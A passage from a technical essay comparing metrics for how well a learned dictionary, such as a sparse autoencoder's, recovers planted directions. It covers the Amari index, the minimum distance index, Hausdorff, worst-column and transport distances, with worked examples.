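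The shortened problem is not generally guaranteed to give the best matching, but the dual prices let us check the result. We recompute the full cosine matrix in blocks, without storing it, and look for pairs with $C_{ij} > u_i + v_j$. If there are none, the prices are valid for the full matrix and the matching is optimal for it. If there are some, raising each row's price by its largest violation makes the prices valid, and the sum of the new prices is an upper limit on the best total. A block of 1,024 rows needs only about half a gigabyte, so the check can run on machines without enough memory for the whole matrix.

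## The Amari index and the minimum distance index

The assignment score came to SAE research from nonlinear ICA. Linear ICA has other scores that also ignore order and sign. These are computed from a matrix that describes the effect of mixing signals with the true dictionary and then unmixing them with the learned one, rather than from the cosine matrix.

### Mixing and unmixing

The traditional example of ICA is a cocktail party with as many microphones as sound sources (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, 2007, *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution via Linear Prediction*). Each microphone records a different mixture, and the task is to recover the sources from the recordings alone. The same problem arises with electrodes on the scalp, and ICA has become the standard way to preprocess their recordings, according to Pfister, Weichwald and colleagues (2018, *Robustifying Independent Component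 Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise*).

If $s$ holds the $n$ sources and $x$ the $n$ recordings, then $x = As$, where $A$ is a square, invertible *mixing matrix*. An ICA algorithm estimates an *unmixing matrix* $W$ and returns the outputs $y = Wx$. Substituting for $x$ gives

$$y = P s, \qquad P = WA.$$

If $W$ is exactly $A^{-1}$, then $P$ is the identity matrix, but no algorithm can be expected to achieve this, because the data don't determine the order or scale of $A$'s columns. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (Jha, Besserve and Buchholz, 2026) restates a theorem by Pierre Comon that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine $A$ up to these two ambiguities. Sparse coding has the same ambiguities. A $W$ that is correct up to order and scale makes $P$ a scaled permutation matrix, with exactly one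 non-zero entry in each row and each column.

To apply this to dictionaries, let the columns of $A$ be the true directions and the columns of a square matrix $\hat A$ be the learned directions. If $\hat A$ is invertible, its inverse can serve as $W$. Row $i$ of $P$ then gives the amount of each true feature in output $i$, and column $j$ is the code for the true direction $t_j$ in the learned dictionary.

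Computing $P$ requires the true $A$, so ICA researchers use these scores on simulated mixtures. Such tests are useful because the training problem is non-convex and even state-of-the-art algorithms may fail consistently (Mehta, Otto and colleagues, 2025, *Supervised Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Multi-Trial Source Separation*).

### The two halves of the Amari index

Amari, Cichocki and Yang, in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, introduced the index in 1995. They mixed three signals with a random matrix and plotted the index while their algorithm learned to separate them. It is

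$$E(P) = \sum_{i=1}^n \left( \sum_{j=1}^n \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{ik}|} - 1 \right) + \sum_{j=1}^n \left( \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{kj}|} - 1 \right).$$

The first half of the formula works on rows. It divides the sum of the absolute values in a row by the largest of them, then subtracts 1 to remove the largest entry's own contribution. The result is the total interference from the other sources, relative to the strongest one. A row with a single non-zero entry contributes 0, and a row whose entries all have the same absolute value contributes $n - 1$. The second half does the same for columns, so it measures how much a source appears in the other outputs, relative to the output in which it is strongest.

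Either half alone would miss a serious kind of failure. Take the two matrices

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 1 & -0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.01 & -0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $P_1$, both outputs are almost pure copies of the first source, and the second source is nearly lost. The row half is 0.02, but the column half is 2, the largest value it can take for two sources. With $P_2$, the first output is an equal mixture of both sources, and the second output is very faint. Each source appears mainly in the first output, so the column half is 0.02, but the row half is 2. The first failure corresponds roughly to duplicates and the second to merged directions.

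Some ICA researchers use a row-wise score alone. *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices* (Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2012) describes one that divides each squared entry by its row's squared maximum and sums the results. Its advantage is that rescaling an output doesn't change it, but it would give $P_1$ an almost perfect score.

The Amari index takes the maximum of each row separately, without assigning outputs to sources. Several rows may therefore have their maximum in the same column, just as several directions may share a partner in a closest-match score. Here, however, such repeats raise the index, because its column half counts every output that carries a given source.

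### The running example

The true dictionary in the running example is the identity matrix, so $P$ is simply the inverse of the learned dictionary:

$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.707 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.707 & 0 & 0.28 \\ 0 & -1 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \hat A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.414 & 0 & 0 \\ -3.429 & 3.429 & -1 \\ -3.571 & 3.571 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $\hat A$ are the learned directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and the rows of $P$ are the corresponding outputs. The first row has one non-zero entry, so it contributes 0. The second contributes $7.857/3.429 - 1 = 1.29$, and the third contributes 1. The columns contribute $8.414/3.571 - 1 = 1.36$, $7/3.571 - 1 = 0.96$, and 0. The total is 4.61.

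Whether 4.61 is a lot depends on $n$, since the sum can reach $2n(n-1)$, which is 12 for three directions. Dividing by this maximum gives 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, use this normalisation, and so does the function for R that Nordhausen, in *Amari Error*, documents. Other researchers divide by something else. Ilmonen and colleagues write the index with a factor of $1/n$, and Astakhov, Stögbauer and colleagues, in *Spectral Mixture Decomposition by Least Dependent Component Analysis*, use $1/(2n)$. *Stochastic algorithms with descent guarantees for ICA* (2018) gives the name "Amari distance" to a version in which every entry is squared. The same three directions can therefore have any of these scores:

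| Version | Largest possible value | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (Amari and colleagues) | $2n(n-1)$ | 4.61 |
| Divided by $n$ (Ilmonen and colleagues) | $2(n-1)$ | 1.54 |
| Divided by $2n$ (Astakhov and colleagues) | $n-1$ | 0.77 |
| Divided by $2n(n-1)$ (Szabó and Lőrincz) | 1 | 0.38 |
| Squared entries, plain sum (*Stochastic algorithms with descent guarantees for ICA*) | $2n(n-1)$ | 4.09 |

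*Second-order Approximation of Minimum Discrimination Information in Independent Component Analysis* (2021) adds another variation by plotting its averages multiplied by 100. A reader can't compare Amari values from two papers without checking the formula in each. From here on, "Amari index" means the version that ranges from 0 to 1.

### Scale and direction of comparison

The index doesn't depend on the order or signs of the outputs, but it does depend on their scale. Multiplying a row of $P$ by a constant doesn't change the row half of the index, but it changes the column half, which compares that output with the others. If we multiply the first row by 100 in the running example, the index falls from 0.38 to 0.28, even though no direction has changed. Perfect separation scores 0 at any scale, so the problem affects only imperfect solutions, which are the ones we want to rank.

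The remedy is to fix a scale beforehand. According to Ilmonen and colleagues, the general practice in signal processing is to give the sources and outputs unit variance. Nordhausen's function can rescale the rows of both unmixing matrices to unit length, which would change the score in the running example only to 0.39. For dictionaries, taking $W$ as the inverse of a matrix with unit-length columns also fixes the scale. Nordhausen also warns that the mixing matrix in some ICA packages is the transpose of the one in others. Combining matrices from packages with different conventions without transposing one gives a meaningless $P$.

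The index also depends on which dictionary we invert. *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (2022) defines it for any two invertible matrices $A$ and $B$, using the product $A^{-1}B$. If $A$ is the true dictionary and $B$ the learned one, the product in the running example is $\hat A$ itself and the index is 0.22. Swapping the two dictionaries gives 0.38. The index is commonly called the "Amari distance", but it is not symmetric and so is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Anyone comparing two trained dictionaries with it should compute both values.

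### Nearly parallel directions

The near duplicate produces the entries of about 3.5 in the running example, which look odd in a comparison of unit vectors because their cosines cannot exceed 1. To express $e_1$ in the learned dictionary, we can start with $1.414\,w_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and then cancel the 1 in the second coordinate. The only other learned direction with a nonzero second coordinate is $w_3$, where it is just 0.28, so we add $-3.571\,w_3$. This introduces a large third coordinate, which $-3.429\,w_2$ cancels.

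Two directions in a plane show the general pattern. Suppose the true directions are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the learned ones are $w_1 = e_1$ and $w_2 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\cot\theta \\ 0 & 1/\sin\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

As the angle $\theta$ between the learned directions approaches 0, the entries in the second column grow without limit, and at $\theta = 0$ the inverse does not exist. The Amari index is therefore undefined for a dictionary with an exact duplicate if $W$ is defined as the dictionary's inverse.

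As $w_2$ turns from the correct direction, at 90 degrees, towards $w_1$, the index rises to 0.43 at 45 degrees and then falls towards 0.25 as $w_2$ approaches $w_1$. It falls because the index divides by the largest entry in each row. Below 45 degrees the largest entry in the first row is $\cot\theta$, so the row half scores the first output as a measurement of the second source, and its penalty shrinks with the angle. The column half penalizes the fact that both outputs now carry the second source, but that penalty can't exceed 1. The index is therefore a poor guide for ranking dictionaries with both faults, since it gives a near duplicate a better score than a direction halfway between two true ones.

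Small errors also have a larger effect when the true directions are close together. When a learned direction is off by 2 degrees, within the plane it shares with a second learned direction, part of its feature leaks into the second output. The leak is about 0.035 if the two learned directions are orthogonal and 0.11 if they are 18 degrees apart, although the cosine with the true direction is 0.9994 in both cases. This sensitivity makes sense in signal separation, where the leak is audible, but it may mislead a researcher who only wants to know whether the directions are right.

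### The minimum distance index

Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2010), in *A New Performance Index for ICA*, proposed an index that does match outputs with sources. It measures how close $P$ can come to the identity matrix if we may reorder its rows and multiply each by any non-zero number:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} \, \inf_{C} \, \| C P - I \|,$$

where $C$ ranges over all scaled permutation matrices and the norm is the Frobenius norm. There are infinitely many choices of $C$, but the problem reduces to an assignment problem in two steps.

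Suppose first that we have decided to match row $p_i$ of $P$ with source $j$. The best multiple of $p_i$ is its closest approach to $e_j$, and the squared distance that remains is

$$\min_c \| c\, p_i - e_j \|^2 = 1 - \frac{p_{ij}^2}{\sum_k p_{ik}^2}.$$

The fraction on the right is the squared cosine between row $i$ and the $j$-th coordinate direction. It remains to choose the matching. Writing $\tilde P_{ij}$ for these fractions, we get

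$$D = \sqrt{\frac{n - \max_M \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \tilde P_{ij}}{n-1}},$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the maximum, and Ilmonen and colleagues use it for this purpose.

The index lies between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1 because the entries of $\tilde P$ add up to $n$, and the $n$ cyclic shifts of one matching together use every entry exactly once. Their totals average 1, so the best matching has a total of at least 1. The index reaches 1 when all the rows of $P$ point in the same direction, so that all the outputs are copies of one signal.

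In the running example, the squared cosines are:

| | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| output for $w_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output for $w_2$ | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.041 |
| output for $w_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best matching pairs $w_1$ with $e_1$, $w_2$ with $e_3$, and $w_3$ with $e_2$, the same as for the assignment score. Its total is $1 + 0.041 + 0.5 = 1.541$, so $D = \sqrt{1.459/2} \approx 0.85$.

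This is close to the worst possible value, although the dictionary's assignment score is 0.66. The two scores differ most on $w_2$, which is exactly $-e_3$. The assignment score gives this pair a 1, but its entry in the table above is 0.041. A linear output that recovers the coefficient of $w_2$ must be orthogonal to both $w_1$ and $w_3$, so it must be proportional to $(-3.43, 3.43, -1)$. Because $w_1$ and $w_3$ are wrong, the output for $w_2$ consists mostly of $e_1$ and $e_2$. The minimum distance index measures how well a linear map separates the signals, and one wrong direction can distort the outputs for correct ones. Sparse coding does not rely on a linear map to find the codes, so for dictionaries I would count this as a fault in the index rather than in $w_2$.

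On the other hand, the index behaves sensibly in the two-direction case, where it equals $\cos\theta$ and rises all the way as $w_2$ approaches $w_1$:

| Angle between $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Amari index | Minimum distance index | Assignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 45° | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 16° | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 5° | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

### What the minimum distance index leaves unchanged

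The main advantage of the minimum distance index over the Amari index is that rescaling the outputs doesn't change its value, because it is already a minimum over all scales. Researchers can therefore compare algorithms with different scaling conventions without standardising their outputs first.

The true dictionary still needs a fixed scale. If we multiply the true direction $e_2$ by 10 in the running example, $D$ falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Ilmonen and colleagues accept this, since it seems more natural to them to fix the truth and adjust the estimate. They also considered allowing changes of scale on both sides, but that version doesn't work. For two sources, it gives a perfect 0 to every matrix of the form

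$$P = \begin{pmatrix} p_{11} & 0 \\ p_{21} & p_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

with non-zero diagonal entries, however large the interference $p_{21}$ is. By enlarging the first row and shrinking the first column to match, and doing the reverse for the second row and column, we can keep the diagonal entries at 1 and make $p_{21}$ as small as we like. The matrix in the two-direction example has the same form after reordering, so this version would call $w_2$ perfect at every angle above zero.

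The minimum distance index is also easier to analyse statistically. For large samples, its square behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with an average that can be predicted from the variances of the off-diagonal entries of the unmixing matrix. A comparable result is hard to obtain for the Amari index because it uses absolute values, and *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (2014) favours the minimum distance index for this reason.

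Ilmonen and colleagues used this theory to compare algorithms on three sources with different distributions. For FastICA, a popular algorithm that can extract the sources one after another, the predicted average of $N(n-1)D^2$ for $N$ samples was 50.74 when it found the sources in one order and 31.78 in the reverse order. At 100,000 samples, these figures correspond to values of $D$ around 0.016 and 0.013. Both values are tiny, but the order in which FastICA happens to find the sources noticeably affects its accuracy.

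### Subspaces and nonlinear mixtures

Sometimes a source has several dimensions that belong together, such as the two channels of a stereo recording. ICA researchers then try to recover only the source's subspace, because the data do not determine a basis within it. Szabó and Lőrincz adapt the Amari index to $M$ sources of $d$ dimensions each. They split $P$ into $d \times d$ blocks, replace each block with the sum of its absolute values, and apply the usual formula to the resulting $M \times M$ table, dividing by $2M(M-1)$. The index is 0 exactly when $P$ is a block permutation matrix, with one non-zero block in each row and column of blocks.

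Suppose the true sources are the planes spanned by $e_1, e_2$ and by $e_3, e_4$, and a learner finds both planes but returns directions rotated by 45 degrees within each. The ordinary Amari index is 0.33 and the assignment score is 0.71. The block index is 0, which is correct if only the planes matter. In what looks like their hardest test, Szabó and Lőrincz mixed 50 two-dimensional sources shaped like English and Greek letters. With 30,000 samples, their algorithm reached an average block index of 0.0058.

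The block version requires a list of which outputs belong together. Szabó and Lőrincz obtain this list with a search that swaps outputs between groups, so a high index may come from good directions in the wrong groups. Sums of absolute values also change when we rotate the basis inside a block, unless the block is zero. An imperfect result can therefore score differently in two equally valid bases.

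For nonlinear ICA, the mixing is a function $f$ and the unmixing a function $g$, so there are no matrices to multiply. Gresele and colleagues, in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), use their Jacobians instead, the matrices of partial derivatives that describe each function near a point. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) writes the resulting score as

$$d(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ E\big( J_g(x)\, J_f(f^{-1}(x)) \big) \Big],$$

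where $E$ is the Amari index and the average runs over the data. By the chain rule, the product inside is the Jacobian of $g \circ f$, which maps true sources to outputs. If it is a scaled permutation matrix at every point, each output depends on one source only. The pairing can't change from place to place if the Jacobian varies continuously and stays invertible, because switching from one permutation to another would require some entries to pass through zero.

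Unlike the assignment score on activations, this score does not penalise nonlinear relationships, so a model that recovers the cube of each source gets a perfect 0. However, computing it requires differentiating the true mixing function, which is possible only in simulations.

### Why the indices fail for overcomplete dictionaries

Both indices assume that there are no more directions than dimensions. When there are fewer, the pseudo-inverse can replace the inverse, as Astakhov and colleagues allow, because $A^{+}A$ is still the identity matrix if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent. An SAE normally has more latents than input dimensions, in which case the columns of its dictionary cannot be linearly independent.

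With $d$ directions in $n < d$ dimensions, an unmixing matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, so $P = WA$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of rank at most $n$. A scaled permutation matrix of that size has rank $d$, so $P$ cannot be one. This is true whether $W$ is a pseudo-inverse, the transposed dictionary (which makes $P$ the Gram matrix of inner products when recovery is perfect) or the encoder of an SAE. Neither index can therefore be 0, even if every learned direction is correct.

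Three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, show how bad this can be:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Here $AA^{\top} = \tfrac32 I$, so the pseudo-inverse is $A^{+} = \tfrac23 A^{\top}$. If the learner returns exactly these vectors, then

$$P = A^{+}A = \frac13 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

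Every row and every column contributes $4/2 - 1 = 1$, so the total is 6 and the Amari index is 0.5. The Gram matrix is the same table multiplied by $3/2$, so it also gives 0.5. A perfect dictionary therefore scores worse than the flawed one in the running example.

Increases above 0.5 are not a reliable measure of error either, because the index can stay at 0.5 as the learned vectors move away from the true ones. If we rotate all three learned vectors by an angle $\varphi$ of up to 30 degrees, each row of $P$ has, apart from a common factor, one entry of size $\cos\varphi$ and two of sizes $\tfrac12\cos\varphi \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\sin\varphi$. The last two add up to $\cos\varphi$, so each row still contributes 1, and so does each column. At 30 degrees, every learned direction lies halfway between the lines of two true ones, which is as far from the true lines as it can be. The assignment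 score has fallen from 1 to 0.87, but the Amari index is still 0.5.

The minimum distance index does respond to the rotation, rising from 0.71 to 0.87. However, its lowest possible value climbs with the number of directions. Let $v_i$ be row $i$ of $W$, let $M = AA^{\top}$, and assume that the true directions span the space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\tilde P_{ij} = \frac{(v_i^{\top} a_j)^2}{v_i^{\top} M v_i} \le a_j^{\top} M^{-1} a_j.$$

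A matching uses each $j$ once, and the right-hand sides add up to the trace of $M^{-1}AA^{\top}$, which is $n$. No matching can therefore have a total above $n$, and

$$D \ge \sqrt{\frac{d - n}{d - 1}},$$

a bound that $W = A^{+}$ reaches. For the 16 directions in 8 dimensions that Song and colleagues planted, the best possible score is 0.73. For Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions it is 0.98, so everything from perfect recovery to complete failure has to fit between 0.98 and 1. We could stretch that interval, but we would only end up with another assignment score, on a table that is harder to interpret than the cosines.

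Both indices count every leak between linear outputs as an error, even though a sparse code can remove such leaks afterwards. Suppose an SAE uses the three plane vectors as both encoder rows and decoder columns, with no offsets. For the input $s a_1$ with $s > 0$, the encoder computes $(s, -s/2, -s/2)$, and ReLU turns this into $(s, 0, 0)$. The SAE exactly recovers every input that has one active feature, yet the Amari index of its encoder is 0.5. The nonlinear version doesn't help, because a latent that ReLU sets to zero has a row of zeros in the Jacobian, which makes the formula divide by zero.

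SAE researchers don't seem to have used either index, though there may be exceptions. Song, O'Neill, Korznikov and their colleagues all score recovery with closest matches or one-to-one matchings. Both indices would be usable in a small test with a square, invertible dictionary, and the minimum distance index would be the safer choice. For overcomplete dictionaries, researchers need distances that compare the directions themselves and don't require an inverse.

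## Distances between overcomplete dictionaries

Researchers in sparse coding and compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) work with overcomplete dictionaries, so their scores don't require inverting a dictionary. They usually report a distance based on the angles between individual directions, where zero means that two dictionaries agree.

### The K-SVD toolbox distance

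K-SVD is a widely used dictionary learner that alternates between computing sparse codes for a fixed dictionary and updating the directions one at a time. Rubinstein (2007), in *util/ksvd utils/dictdist.m*, supplies a short comparison function. For each true direction it finds the smallest value of one minus the absolute cosine, and it averages these values over the $d$ true directions:

$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i} \min_j \, (1 - C_{ij}).$$

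This distance is one minus the closest-match score from the true dictionary to the learned one, so it has the same weakness. It is zero for a learned dictionary that contains every true direction and a thousand useless ones. In the running example it is 0.20, or 0.11 with the two dictionaries swapped.

The function also returns the share of true directions that have a learned direction within 0.01, or about 8 degrees. The pairwise detection rate at 0.99 uses greedy matching to prevent two true directions from sharing a learned one. Such sharing is rare at this tolerance, so the two results are usually close. Both are one third in the running example. The threshold can make a large difference. In one test in *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries* (Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, 2013), the detection rate was close to zero at 0.99 and about 75% at 0.97.

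Rubinstein's code introduces a small flaw that is not in the formula by multiplying each column by the sign of its first entry before comparing columns. This step is unnecessary because the formula takes absolute values, and it turns any column whose first entry is zero into a column of zeros. Random dictionaries almost never have such columns, but four of the six columns in the running example start with zero, so the code can't score that example.

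### From cosines to distances

There are several ways to turn the cosine between two directions into a distance. In 2011, Skretting and Engan, in *Learned dictionaries for sparse image representation*, listed the angle, its sine, and the straight-line distance between the two unit vectors. The sine is the error left over when one direction has to represent the other. With the K-SVD cost added, the options compare as follows:

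| Absolute cosine | K-SVD cost | Angle | Sine | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8° | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 16° | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.707 | 0.29 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 90° | 1 | 1.41 |

The K-SVD cost is the most lenient towards small errors, because it grows with the square of the angle when the angle is small. Most of the distances below use the straight-line version,

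$$g_{ij} = \sqrt{2(1 - C_{ij})},$$

which is the distance from $t_i$ to $w_j$ or to $-w_j$, whichever is nearer.

A *metric* is a function that is zero exactly when two objects are the same, is symmetric, and satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$. For dictionaries, the triangle inequality connects recovery of the true dictionary with agreement between training runs. If two runs learn dictionaries a distance $D$ apart, at least one of them must be at least $D/2$ from the true dictionary, even if the true dictionary is unknown.

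The K-SVD cost fails the triangle inequality even for single directions. For three directions in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 0.29 between neighboring directions but 1 between the first and last. The straight-line distance $g$ satisfies the inequality. Reversing a direction doesn't change $g$, so for any $x$, $y$ and $z$ we can choose the signs of $y$ and then $z$ so that $g(x, y)$ and $g(y, z)$ are ordinary distances between points. The ordinary distance from $x$ to $z$ is at most their sum, and $g(x, z)$ is no larger than that distance.

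Because of the absolute value, however, a vector and its reverse are at distance zero even though they differ. This makes $g$ a *pseudo-metric*, as is any distance between dictionaries that is built from it and satisfies the other two properties. Chevallier and colleagues (2014) point this out and consider it desirable, since they want to ignore sign. Equivalently, $g$ is a true metric on lines through the origin. For an SAE whose activations are never negative, the formula can use signed cosines instead, which gives the ordinary Euclidean distance, a metric on vectors.

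### The worst column

Theorems about dictionary recovery usually bound the error of the worst column. Schnass (2014), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, defines the distance between two dictionaries as the largest straight-line distance between corresponding columns. "Corresponding" here means in the same position. This is enough for a proof, because the proof can pick one of the $2^d\, d!$ copies of the true dictionary that differ only in order and sign. There are 48 such copies in the running example. To score a trained dictionary, we have to search over them:

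$$d_{\max} = \min_{\pi} \max_i \, g_{i\,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all full matchings and $g$ already takes care of the signs.

Operations researchers call this a bottleneck assignment problem. We can solve it by choosing a limit, keeping only the pairs with a cost below it, and testing whether they contain a full matching. If they do, we lower the limit, and if not, we raise it. In the running example, the matching $e_1$–$w_1$, $e_2$–$w_3$, $e_3$–$w_2$ has costs of 0.77, 1.20 and 0. Every other matching includes a pair at 1.41, so the worst-column error is 1.20.

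A small worst-column error guarantees that no direction is missing. If the error is $\varepsilon$, every true direction has its own learned direction with a cosine of at least $1 - \varepsilon^2/2$. An error below 0.14 therefore implies that some one-to-one matching detects every direction at 0.99. It also limits the damage to any signal. After we reorder the learned columns and fix their signs, using them with the true code $f$ gives

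$$\| A f - \hat A f \| \le \sum_i |f_i| \, \| a_i - \hat a_i \| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |f_i|.$$

A small average error, by contrast, does not rule out losing a feature entirely. If a learner finds 16,383 of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 16,384 planted directions exactly and returns something orthogonal in place of the last, the mean error is about 0.00009, while the worst-column error is 1.41. The learner has lost every signal that consists of that feature alone.

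Schnass's main theorem assumes that the true dictionary $A$ spreads its directions evenly enough for $AA^{\top}$ to be a multiple of the identity, and that the coefficients have random signs and fall off quickly enough in size. Given $N$ training signals, with $N / \log N$ on the order of $d^3 n$, with high probability the K-SVD objective has a local minimum within a distance on the order of $d N^{-1/4}$ of the true dictionary. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many signals. K-SVD may not reach this minimum, because its sparse coding step is only approximate.

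The worst-column error is too coarse a score for trained dictionaries. A single unrecovered direction out of thousands raises it to nearly 1.41, and it stays there if a thousand more are unrecovered.

### The mean angle and the Hausdorff distance

Skretting and Engan wanted a distance that didn't depend on the order of the columns or require an optimal pairing. They take the angle from each direction of either dictionary to its closest counterpart in the other, and average over both dictionaries. With $\theta_{ij} = \arccos C_{ij}$,

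$$\beta = \frac{1}{d + d'} \Big( \sum_i \min_j \theta_{ij} + \sum_j \min_i \theta_{ij} \Big).$$

In the running example, the angles for $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are 45, 45 and 0 degrees, and those for $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are 45, 0 and 16 degrees. The mean of all six is 25 degrees.

The formula is symmetric, unlike the K-SVD distance. Skretting and Engan prefer angles to cosines because, they say, the result then obeys the triangle inequality for dictionaries of the same size. Chevallier and colleagues repeat this claim in 2014, but it is false. The dictionaries $\{a, a\}$, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{b, b\}$, with $a$ and $b$ orthogonal, are a counterexample. Between $\{a, a\}$ and $\{a, b\}$, only $b$ lacks an exact match, so the distance is $90/4 = 22.5$ degrees. The distance from $\{a, b\}$ to $\{b, b\}$ is also 22.5 degrees. But $\{a, a\}$ and $\{b, b\}$ are 90 degrees apart, twice the sum of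 the other two distances. The claim would still fail if exact duplicates were banned, because near duplicates give almost the same numbers. The argument that infers distance from the truth from disagreement between runs is therefore not valid for the mean angle.

The Hausdorff distance also starts from closest matches, but it takes the worst of them instead of the average:

$$d_H = \max \Big( \max_i \min_j g_{ij}, \; \max_j \min_i g_{ij} \Big).$$

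It does obey the triangle inequality. If every direction in one dictionary is within $r$ of some direction in a second, and every direction in the second is within $s$ of some direction in a third, then every direction in the first is within $r + s$ of some direction in the third. The same argument applies in reverse. In the running example, the distance is 0.77, which is the distance from either $e_1$ or $e_2$ to $w_1$.

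The Hausdorff distance takes a maximum, so most changes don't affect it. If the learner replaced $w_3$ with a copy of $e_2$, it would have two of the three planted directions instead of one. The assignment score would rise from 0.66 to 0.90 and the mean angle would fall from 25 to 15 degrees. The Hausdorff distance would still be 0.77, because no learned atom would be closer to $e_1$ than $w_1$.

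The Hausdorff distance is also never larger than the worst-column error, because any full matching gives every direction a partner at least as far away as its closest match. In the running example, the Hausdorff distance is 0.77 and the worst-column error is 1.20, because under the Hausdorff distance $e_1$ and $e_2$ can both use $w_1$ as their closest match.

Because such sharing is allowed, neither the mean angle nor the Hausdorff distance detects differences in how often a direction occurs. For example, take $\{a, a, b\}$ and $\{a, b, b\}$, again with $a$ and $b$ orthogonal. Every direction in either dictionary has an exact match in the other, so both distances are zero, even though the first dictionary has two latents for $a$ and the second has two for $b$.

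### Transport

The transport distance, also called the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, takes these counts into account. Imagine a total weight of 1 spread equally over the $d$ directions of one dictionary, and ask for the cheapest way to move it so that it covers the $d'$ directions of the other equally. A transport plan $T$ specifies the weight $T_{ij}$ that goes from $t_i$ to $w_j$. For $p \ge 1$, the distance is

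$$d_W = \min_T \Big( \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, g_{ij}^{\,p} \Big)^{1/p} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{d}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{d'}, \quad T_{ij} \ge 0.$$

For $\{a, a, b\}$ and $\{a, b, b\}$, one third of the weight has to move from $a$ to $b$, a distance of 1.41. With $p = 1$, the distance between the dictionaries is 0.47.

When the dictionaries are the same size, this is an assignment problem. Multiplying $T$ by $d$ gives a non-negative matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1, so by Birkhoff's theorem at least one permutation is as cheap as the best plan. We can therefore run the Hungarian algorithm on the table of costs $g_{ij}^{\,p}$ and divide the smallest total by $d$. The costs in the running example are:

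| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $e_2$ | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| $e_3$ | 1.41 | 0 | 0.28 |

The best matching is again $e_1$–$w_1$, $e_2$–$w_3$, $e_3$–$w_2$. For $p = 1$ its total is 1.97 and the transport distance is 0.66. The assignment score is also 0.66, but only by coincidence, since it measures similarity and the distance measures error. With signed cosines the best matching changes, as it did for the assignment score, and the distance rises to 0.82.

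For $p = 2$, the transport distance is the assignment score in another form. The squared cost of a pair is $2(1 - C_{ij})$, so the cheapest matching is the one with the largest total cosine, and

$$d_W = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \text{MCC})}.$$

In the running example this gives 0.82. The formula also shows how to apply the triangle inequality to assignment scores. Suppose two runs have a PW-MCC of $m$, and the true dictionary is the same size as theirs. At least one run's distance from the true dictionary is at least half the distance between the runs, so its GT-MCC is at most $1 - (1 - m)/4$. With a PW-MCC of 0.6, for example, the two runs cannot both have a GT-MCC above 0.90. Even a perfect PW-MCC does not guarantee a high GT-MCC, because both runs may have made the same mistakes.

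The choice of $p$ can change the matching. Suppose one matching of two directions has cosines of 1 and 0.5, and the other has 0.76 twice. The second has the larger total cosine, so it is optimal under both $p = 2$ and the assignment score. With $p = 1$, the first is optimal because its pair distances are 0 and 1, while those of the second are both 0.69. In general, $p = 1$ is more likely than a larger $p$ to favor a matching with one exact pair and one bad pair. As $p$ grows, the pair with the largest distance counts for more, and for dictionaries of equal size the overall distance approaches the worst-column error.

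The triangle inequality holds for every $p \ge 1$. With equal sizes, we can follow the best matching from one dictionary to a second and then the best matching from the second to a third. This gives a matching from the first to the third, and no pair in it costs more than the two steps it combines. The distances compare as follows:

| Distance | Symmetric | Triangle inequality | $\{a,a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,b\}$ | Running example |
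|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD toolbox | no | no | 0 | 0.20 |
| Worst column | yes | yes | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Mean angle | yes | no | 0° | 25° |
| Hausdorff | yes | yes | 0 | 0.77 |
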